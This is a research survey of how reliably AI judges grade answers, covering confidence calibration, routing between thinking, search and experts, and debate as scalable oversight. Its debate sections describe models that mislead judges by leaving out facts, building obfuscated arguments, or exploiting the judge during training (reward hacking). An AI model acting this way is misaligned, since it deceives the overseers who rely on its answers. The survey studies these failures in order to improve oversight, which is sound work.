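If the prompt includes the date, a judge can work out that its knowledge is a year or two old. It can also reason that mayors leave office and companies change their products, so a conflict with its memory may not be an error. More thinking can help with these inferences because they rely on facts the judge already has. But it can't work out who became mayor of Paris just by thinking longer. Without outside information, the best verdict it can reach is usually "cannot verify". If it has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", thinking may only make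 it less confident in its guess.

Kim and colleagues also gave models larger thinking budgets on 100 citations. Once the models had enough room to finish their answers, bigger budgets didn't improve the results.

Thinking can help more when the judge has a search tool, because it can prompt the judge to search. Phukan and colleagues tested this with question-answering agents. At high reasoning effort, nearly all of the agents could find out whether a public figure had died when asked directly. Some questions only implied this, such as one asking which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword, after Tony Hoare had died in March 2026. Accuracy on these indirect questions was lower than on direct ones by a median of 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 points at high effort.

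In one set of tests, GPT-5.4 ran no search for 58.5% of the indirect questions about deaths when set to low effort. At high effort, that share fell to 2.5%, and GPT-5.4 did better than every other model. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search for 23% at high effort. Similarly, a judge will probably pass an answer that recommends Hoare unless something prompts it to check whether he is alive.

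## Can a judge tell that it lacks a fact before it rules?

A developer who runs a judge on new answers has no labels, so they have to guess which verdicts are wrong, and why, before choosing a remedy. The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. More thinking might correct the verdict on the laptop lease, and a search might correct the one on the crane. If the answer concerns a company's internal accounts, probably only an expert with access to the accounts can correct the verdict.

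The judge's own behaviour gives some clues. The table shows what each one should detect, given how the two kinds of error are defined.

| Signal | Errors it can detect | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low stated confidence | Missing facts that the judge is unsure about | False or outdated facts it is sure of |
| Different verdicts in repeated runs | Guesses, careless reasoning, borderline cases | Any error the judge repeats every time |
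| A short and a long run disagree | Reasoning-bound errors, some recall failures | Missing facts |
| No stable closed-book answer | Missing facts, recall failures | False stored facts, and errors on questions the judge can answer |

A judge that has firmly stored a twenty-four-month limit for short-term leases gets past all four.

### Stated confidence

The cheapest signal is to ask the judge how likely its verdict is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error measures the departure from this by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence:

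$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_i - \text{conf}_i\bigr|$$

Here $n_i$ of the $N$ verdicts fall in bin $i$, and $\text{acc}_i$ and $\text{conf}_i$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 39.3 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was close to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 12.1 points. Some judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so either the scoring was stricter than one choice per pair or the wrong answers were unusually convincing. The gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller on ordinary items.

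Warning judges against overconfidence can improve their calibration. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) told judges that they had been overconfident in past evaluations and had them argue both sides before deciding. The calibration error fell from 12.7 to 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 and from 9.1 to 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly because of the warning. The error of the older GPT-4o fell from 8.0 to 4.1, so newer judges weren't consistently better calibrated. The longer prompt lowered the older judges' accuracy by 1.8 points on average, while the newer judges' accuracy rose slightly. The judges could read the source document they were checking text against, so their doubts were probably about how to interpret the evidence. The test therefore shows little about whether a judge notices that it lacks a fact.

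A well-calibrated judge may also fail to show the developer which verdicts to check. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it gives its right and wrong verdicts the same confidence.

Calibration also varies by subject. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 13 judges, most of them small, on eight subjects. They fitted corrections to the judges' stated probabilities in one subject and applied them in another. A transferred standard correction did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler correction fitted on only 16 labelled answers from the new subject.

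Developers could instead read the probability the model assigns to its verdict token, but fewer and fewer have access to it. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never returned these probabilities, and Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. Even where they are available, they may not help. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdicts in a structured format, at least 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999 for both right and wrong verdicts.

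### Repeated runs

If a judge lacks a fact and guesses, its verdict may change from run to run. Tian and colleagues also measured confidence by asking for each verdict ten times and taking the share of the majority. For GPT-4o, this measure was even less well calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an error of 47.1 points. GPT-4o usually gave the same verdict across runs, whether that verdict was right or wrong.

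In the extreme case described in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a judge that always picks the first response has perfect agreement between runs and the worst possible position bias. Averaging more runs doesn't help, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging over several judges doesn't either if they share the error.

Rewording a prompt reveals more than repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right under an equivalent phrasing from those that recur under every phrasing. In the first case, the model could reach the fact without outside help. Without labels, the developer can see only that the verdicts differ, not which one is right, but the disagreement is still a reason to have the judge think longer before paying for a search.

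A model can repeat an error when a question is reworded, even if it has the fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted the wrong answers of three small models by whether the model had the right answer stored and whether it was certain of the wrong one. All four combinations occurred, so a model's certainty doesn't show whether it has the fact. The errors that models made with certainty despite having the fact were also more consistent across prompts than other errors.

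### A short run against a long one

A developer can also compare the judge's quick verdict with the one it reaches after long thinking. If the verdicts differ, that suggests the judge had something left to work out, as with the months in the laptop lease. The developer learns little if they match, because a judge that lacks the fact will often give the same verdict both times, as it would on the crane lease.

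A judge's grades can also differ between a short and a long run because of noise. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges with a rubric graded the same answers at different effort levels. Higher effort changed GPT-5.6 Luna's average grade by only 0.001, but it reduced the standard deviation of repeated grades of the same answer from 0.080 to 0.038. Many differences between a short and a long run would therefore also have appeared between two short runs, so the developer should compare how often grades differ in each case.

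The same result complicates the use of repeated runs. If longer thinking makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate, ten long runs will agree more often than ten short ones and wrongly appear more trustworthy.

### The question without the answer

The most direct test for a missing fact is to ask the judge the question closed-book. In the earlier example, a judge that grades by solving the question itself had 70% closed-book accuracy on four-option questions, and so gave wrong verdicts on 20% of the answers. At 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, half its verdicts would be wrong. Consistent with this, *Competence, Not Accuracy* found that judges were at chance on research mathematics, where their competence was near its minimum, but usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

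The 20% figure depends on the judge and the answering model making their mistakes independently. If the judge's own wrong answer always matched the wrong answer it was grading, the error rate would be 30%. Two models trained on much the same data could easily share many of their mistakes.

Measuring closed-book accuracy requires a sample with known answers. For a single new item, the developer sees the judge's answer but not whether it is right. Asked for the longest lease that counts as short-term under IFRS 16, the judge may decline to answer, or say twelve months once and eighteen the next time. Either response suggests that it lacks this fact or can't reliably recall it, so a search would be worth trying. If the judge gives the same wrong answer every time, such as twenty-four months, the developer gets no such warning.

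A judge that passes the closed-book test can still give a wrong verdict. According to *S2J*, judges misjudged between 14% and 37% of the problems they could solve, apparently because they solved problems less well while evaluating someone else's answer. The remedy for those errors is to have the judge write out its own solution first, rather than run a search.

### Contradictions in the reasoning

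Qi and colleagues use the judge's written reasoning as a further signal. Their system checks what share of the reasoning steps agree with the verdict, how evenly the findings on separate claims are split, and whether the passages the judge quotes appear in the source. On three of the grading criteria used at the job site Indeed, it flagged 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, and these contained 71% to 88% of the errors. These figures are for the cut-off that best separated right from wrong verdicts, so results on new data might be somewhat worse.

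Checking whether a judge's reasoning agrees with its verdict is a good way to find slips, such as passing an answer after noticing a mistake in it. The check is less useful for finding missing facts, because a judge can reason consistently from a false premise. On a public fact-checking set, 59% of the errors came with reasoning that largely agreed with the wrong verdict, even though the judge was given the evidence.

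### Letting the judge decline

A judge could report that it can't tell. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models are usually right when they decline, but that reasoning models often answer questions that have no answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites similar evidence that large models given too little context tend to answer wrongly instead of declining.

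An explicit option to decline can also make models decline questions they could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models had to choose between two answers or "Unknown". When "Unknown" was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had chosen it. The paper's conclusion that declining was a bias rather than an inability seems too strong, because a model that knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 66%. On that reading, the models declined about a third of these questions needlessly.

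The models were also poor at explaining why they had declined. When asked whether they had declined because of their own inability or because of the question, they attributed it to the question in at least 94.6% of cases. A developer who relied on that explanation would rewrite the question when the judge instead needed a fact or a little more reasoning.

How often a judge declines also depends heavily on the model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that grade answers about images. When it added a "not applicable" option, GPT-5 mini declined nearly half of one group of deliberately altered items, while LLaVA-Critic, a model trained for judging, rarely declined.

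### One number, several causes

Even a reliable measure of uncertainty might not show how to respond to it. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single right answer, so any uncertainty came from gaps in the model's knowledge. Another had several acceptable answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third left out a detail needed to answer the question.

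One study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored how well each measure picked out the bad responses, from 0 for random selection to 1 for perfect selection. Stated confidence averaged 0.61 on questions with one right answer and 0.26 on questions with several. The measure that did best on questions with one right answer scored 0.64 on those and 0.39 on the others.

The measures failed in opposite directions. If a model splits its probability evenly between two acceptable answers, each gets 50%, and the model looks unsure even though it has the relevant knowledge. When a question was ambiguous, the models usually picked one reading and answered confidently, so they looked more certain than on questions they got wrong.

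A judge probably has the same problem. Its confidence may be low because it lacks a fact, or because two grades are equally defensible, in which case a search would waste money. It may also be highly confident when the grading rule is unclear. Goloburda and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and their "knowledge" category does not separate absent facts from failed recall or poor reasoning. No published measure seems to make that distinction for judges.

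### RACER: when to pay for thinking

A developer can train a program to predict which remedy will help instead of relying on one signal. RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), Zhang and colleagues' routing method, does this for thinking. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of the question and both responses as input and determines whether the judge should think. It is trained on labeled response pairs that the judge has already evaluated both with and without thinking.

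The basic aim is to get as many verdicts right as possible within a budget. But a router trained on one mix of questions may overspend or choose badly on another, so RACER plans for the worst case within a set $\mathcal{U}$ of altered versions of the training data:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\rho\,\in\,\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho\,\in\,\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[c] \le C$$

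Here $\pi$ is the routing rule, $r$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the cost relative to a verdict without thinking, and $C$ is the budget. Each $\tilde\rho$ contains the same pairs as the training data but with different weights.

In the worst case for accuracy, pair $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{(\bar r - r_i)/\tau}$, where $\bar r$ is the average accuracy and $\tau$ controls how pessimistic the method is. A pair the judge gets wrong counts 2.7 times as much as one it gets right at $\tau = 1$, and 7.4 times as much at $\tau = 0.5$. In the worst case for computation, pairs that use more computation get more weight. During training, a penalty on computation rises when the worst-case computation exceeds the budget, so the router learns to reserve thinking for pairs where it adds enough accuracy to justify the penalty.

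On data like its training set, RACER matched and often beat a judge that always uses thinking mode, with about half the compute. On three benchmarks outside the training data, with a budget of four times the compute of non-thinking mode, its accuracy was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% with the three sizes of Qwen3 judge. That was 0.6 to 1.1 points above the best competing router at each size. For the smallest and largest judges, RACER also used slightly more compute than that competitor, which may explain part of its lead.

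In a separate test of the protection against changed data, Zhang and colleagues trained a router on questions where thinking cost 3.4 times as much as not thinking, then moved it to questions where it cost 4.7 times as much. The version that was cautious about cost stayed within budget but was less accurate. The protection's reweighting can only make existing pairs count for more, so it can't prepare the router for last month's events if the training data contain nothing about them.

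RACER also can't supply a missing fact, and its objective handles such cases badly. If the judge is wrong both with and without thinking, both modes get a reward of zero, but thinking uses more compute. The router therefore learns to judge such pairs without thinking, and nothing marks them as needing a search.

### Routing between three remedies

A router that chooses among longer thinking, a search and an expert would need to know how well each one works on each type of answer. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a judge grades 1,000 answers and each wrong verdict costs the developer $50. Longer thinking costs $0.05 per answer, a search $0.20 and an expert $20. The table shows the error rates.

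| Type of answer | Number | Quick verdict | Thinking | Search | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 400 | 20% | 5% | 18% | 2% |
| Public facts | 400 | 20% | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Internal accounts | 200 | 50% | 49% | 50% | 2% |

The best remedy $a$ is the one with the lowest total cost per answer,

$$\text{price}_a + 50 \times \text{error rate}_a$$

For calculations, this cost is $2.55 with thinking and $9.20 with a search. For public facts, it is $9.55 with thinking and $3.20 with a search. An expert costs $21.00 in every row, which is worth paying only for the internal accounts, where thinking costs $24.55.

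| Policy | Wrong verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict for all | 260 | $13,000 |
| Thinking for all | 194 | $9,750 |
| Search for all | 196 | $10,000 |
| Expert for all | 20 | $21,000 |
| Best remedy for each type | 48 | $6,500 |

Thinking for all and search for all make almost the same number of errors, but on different answers.

This router chooses when to search by the type of answer, not by the judge's confidence. Suppose the developer tries to save money by searching only for the 100 public facts on which the judge is unsure. The quick verdicts on public facts include 80 errors. Suppose the judge is confident in 50 of these because it has stored something false or outdated, which leaves 30 errors among the unsure cases. A search corrects 70% of the errors it is used on, so searching for every public fact leaves 24 errors, while searching only for the unsure cases corrects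 21 and leaves 59. The developer saves $60 on searches, but the 35 extra errors cost $1,750.

At these prices, a search is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an error by 0.4 percentage points, so the judge's confidence is a poor reason to skip one. Consulting an expert is worth the cost only if it lowers that chance by about 40 points, so a good signal that the judge lacks a fact would be much more useful for deciding when to consult one.

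The developer has to measure the error rates in the first table on labelled answers. The 16 labels that were enough to adjust a judge's confidence are too few here, because an error rate of 20% measured on 16 answers has a standard error of 10 points. To show reliably that search has a lower error rate than thinking on public facts (6% against 19%), the developer would need about a hundred labelled answers for each method.

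## What can a judge do when the model it grades knows more?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't do or check alone. The supervisor can be a person or, as in most of the experiments below, a weaker model. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who doesn't understand the science needs help from other AI systems to give useful feedback on the report.

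A knowledge gap between the judge and the model it grades is harder to fix than too little reasoning. The judge can search for a missing fact if it is public, as with the crane lease, but some facts are stored in the answering model's weights and not in any source the judge can consult.

The better-informed model also chooses what to reveal. Suppose it recommends a drug but leaves out a rare interaction it knows about. Every sentence in the answer is true, so a judge that doesn't know about the interaction will find no error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that a model can stay honest and still pursue its own aims by choosing what to disclose.

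### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two models defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments. A judge then reads the transcript and picks the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In most experiments, they assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

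The hope is that a lie gives the opponent something to expose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identified the central assumption that telling the truth is easier for a model than lying, and asked whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

The formal theory mostly concerns judges that lack computing power, not facts. If the debaters have unlimited ability and the judge can only do efficient calculations, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers believe this class is far larger than what the judge could solve alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of transcript bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

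Debaters can save the judge work when checking a calculation with 1,024 steps. One debater commits to the result at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) doubts that such guarantees are the right test, because no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the hardest cases of these problems. A more basic difficulty is that the debaters may narrow their dispute to a claim the judge lacks the facts to check, such as "IFRS 16 counts leases of up to twenty-four months as short-term". *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as an oracle that the debaters and the judge can all consult, and looks for protocols that consult it rarely, assuming that the oracle can answer every question.

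### Hiding a story from the judge

Early experiments created the knowledge gap artificially. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

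| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between no help and full access. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges with a single adviser became less accurate.

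Most of the benefit came from the quotations. Without them, AI judges did worse, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. The judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

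*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks where a text was hidden from the judge with tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. It used nine tasks, four judges, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. On the hidden-text tasks, debate beat unaided judging for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they could read the text. A developer who has the relevant document should therefore give it to the judge instead of having two models argue about it.

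On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when judging copies of itself. Having the judges reason step by step before the verdict made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning in the debate.

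Debate did have one advantage that matters for training. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were about equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones.

These experiments used models that are now outdated, and hiding a text from the judge is only one way to create a knowledge gap. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier, similar study with human debaters, acknowledged that it had not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

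### Newer tests with nothing hidden

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied something closer to a real difference in knowledge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. By design, about half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

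Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but 53 of 92 isn't reliably better than guessing, so this group's results alone don't show that it made them good judges. A second group, who read debates before a group discussion, went from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

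The results for AI judges were mixed. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and three other commercial models hardly changed. All five had answered at least 84% of the questions correctly before the debate, so they already knew most of the facts, and their results are weak evidence about knowledge asymmetry. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, knew less at the start, and its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Reading two fluent arguments apparently made it abandon correct answers.

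In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic can agree or disagree with it, so neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. They used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the claims itself.

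| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked the claims, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

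In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Because a better critic and a judge that checked its claims always occurred together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

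Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. That message mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions by pointing them to the flaw, such as an input on which a program fails. These errors are reasoning-bound because the judge can trace the program on that input without learning any new fact about the world.

A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work together to find and resolve their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with ordinary debate, while the two stronger judges did slightly worse. Stronger judges can apparently learn from the conflict between the models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly found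 that a judge's success in debates rose with its general ability.

All these studies test models that were not trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared models trained through debate with models trained on an AI judge's ordinary feedback. With ordinary feedback, the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge, while with debate it stayed near its peak for many training steps. This is valuable where no labels exist, because a developer without labels couldn't see the collapse and stop training in time. But the experiment used tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to tasks without them.

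### When an argument can transfer a fact

Suppose that one debater states that the limit for short-term leases is twelve months and the other states twenty-four. Neither can quote the standard, and both sound equally sure. If $T$ is the transcript, Bayes' rule gives the judge's odds after reading it:

$$\frac{P(12 \mid T)}{P(24 \mid T)} = \frac{P(12)}{P(24)} \times \frac{P(T \mid 12)}{P(T \mid 24)}$$

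The last fraction compares how likely the debaters would be to produce this transcript if the limit were twelve months and if it were twenty-four. If they would have made the same speeches either way, the fraction is 1 and the judge should not change its belief. More rounds help only if they produce something that would have differed under a different limit.

In practice, the fraction is probably somewhat above 1 for the true answer. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both found that a model wins more often when it defends the correct answer. However, those models' training encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. A model trained only to win debates might argue equally well for either answer.

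A verifiable quotation changes the odds much more. A debater can quote the twelve-month limit from the standard, while its opponent can't find a matching line for twenty-four, so what appears in the transcript depends on which limit is correct. This works only if something outside the debate confirms the quotation. Some AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues also note that a model may have no source to cite for knowledge stored in its parameters. For example, it might know the limit from thousands of documents and be unable to point to one.

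Debate can also transfer knowledge to the judge when a claim breaks into steps, as long as the judge can check the step where the debaters finally disagree. If the dispute had been about the laptops, the opponent would only have had to point to the eight months, and the judge could have counted them. But a dishonest debater may build a long argument that is persuasive and too complicated for anyone to check. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, addresses these "obfuscated arguments". According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, it ensures that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, if certain assumptions about the argument's stability hold.

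An opponent can expose an omission only if it knows the missing fact. In the drug example, an opponent that knows about the interaction can mention it, which gives the judge something to look up. The first model then has to concede the point or deny it, and a denial is easier to catch later than silence. If the opponent doesn't know about the interaction either, the judge won't learn that there was anything to ask.

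### How different the debaters need to be

The original debate proposal suggested using two copies of the same model, which guarantees evenly matched debaters but also gives them the same gaps in knowledge. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, works out how much a debate can gain from differences in what the debaters know.

Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a geometric space and the quality of an answer as how far it reaches in one preferred direction, with a maximum of 1. Let $K$ be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and $\eta$ the value of what the other model knows in addition. Because the extra knowledge lies at right angles to what the first model already has, the two combine by Pythagoras' theorem, and the gain from debate is

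$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K$$

If the models know the same things, $\eta$ is zero and so is the gain. For $K = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the gain is about 0.006, which would hardly justify running a second model. At $\eta = 0.6$ it is 0.2. The gain is therefore substantial only when the models differ a lot in what they know.

Young's result is about what debaters can learn from each other. It assumes a judge that scores every answer perfectly, so debate can improve only the answer. It therefore need not conflict with the hidden-story experiment, where two copies of one model with the same text raised the judge's accuracy by 28 points. That judge was far from perfect, and the copies could inform it because both knew something it didn't. When the judge is ignorant, the gap between the judge and the debaters also matters, and no theory seems to cover both this gap and what the debaters can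 learn from each other.

The theory also shows how debate can fail when each model has part of the answer. If a debater's bonus for arguing selfishly exceeds the benefit of combining the two models' knowledge, both hold back what they know. In the extreme case, they withhold everything, and no knowledge is transferred however many rounds the debate lasts. All of this depends on a linear measure of quality, which Young acknowledges is a simplification.

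Copies of a model also added little in experiments where they discussed a question without a separate judge. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat discuss whether a source supports a claim. The copies could point out details that one of them had missed, but they couldn't supply a missing source or independent knowledge.

Using different models isn't enough either. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model discussed knowledge-heavy questions. After discussion, the share of questions for which the pair's answers included a correct one fell from 74.7% to 65.0%. When each model revised its own answers alone, that share rose to 81.3%. One model often abandoned a right answer to agree with the other. The test covered only 100 questions in a single run, but it suggests that a fact contributed by one model can get lost in the discussion.

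### Persuaded by the reasoning

Instead of setting up a debate, a developer might show the judge the answering model's reasoning. The answer alone can give the judge some information, and the reasoning should give it more. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by giving judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them.

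One question asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" is. The right answer is Lisa Stelly, but the small model Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel. Its reasoning confidently presented invented details as memories, first that Kessel was a fan with a connection to the band, then that she was the girlfriend of a band member's friend. A judge that doesn't know the right answer could mistake these details for evidence.

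The table covers 500 answers by Qwen3-8B to short factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. The table converts these into the percentage of wrong answers that each judge passed and the percentage of right answers that it failed, without and with the reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|
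| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 |

The two weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the overall share of correct verdicts fell from 58.2% to 33.2%.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also marked 44% of the right answers wrong, up from 9%. Its accuracy rose only because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. With the same error rates on an even mix of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. Seeing doubtful reasoning apparently led it to reject answers even when they were right.

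When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers, every judge, even the strong ones, passed more of them after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks convincing even when the answer is wrong.

Another experiment shows how much the judges relied on the presentation of the reasoning. The team inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered it only to 39.2%.

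The judges in these tests had to give a verdict without thinking first, so a judge that checks the reasoning step by step may do better. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the share of Qwen3-8B's answers marked right varies from 23.2% to 44.8% between the paper's experiments on this dataset. The questions or the grading must have differed. Still, a developer with a weak judge should probably hide the reasoning from the judge on factual questions, or check its facts with a search tool first.

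### Half the labels at best

Even a biased judge can help measure how often a model is right, if the developer labels a small random sample by hand and uses those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many labels this can save.

Let $s$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With $n$ labelled answers and $N$ others, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

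$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

If the judge passes 90% of the large set and passes 6 points too many on the labelled answers, the estimate is 84%. The second sum removes the bias but adds noise, because it rests on only $n$ labels. A weighted version of this formula keeps the noise as low as possible, and Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the labels count for at most

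$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The main theorem is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500.

The limit makes sense because a rule that passes every answer agrees with the labels exactly as often as the model is right. A judge that meets the theorem's condition is no more accurate than this rule, so its verdicts can contain only so much information. Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Each of the following judges agrees with the labels on 900 of them:

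| Wrong answers failed (of 100) | Right answers failed (of 900) | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | About 560 |
| 50 | 50 | About 800 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last judge, which passes everything, saves no labels at all.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong. A similar limit applies to the standard correction method if the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts.
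- The method has to be unbiased, and it treats the questions as interchangeable.
- The developer picks the answers to label uniformly at random.
- The judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The last assumption is most natural when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. If grading is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model and save more labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from 2 to 4, so 250 labels might be enough where 1,000 were needed. Running a program against tests or searching for the missing fact could make a judge this accurate. An expert's reference answer could too, but it costs about as much as the label it would replace.

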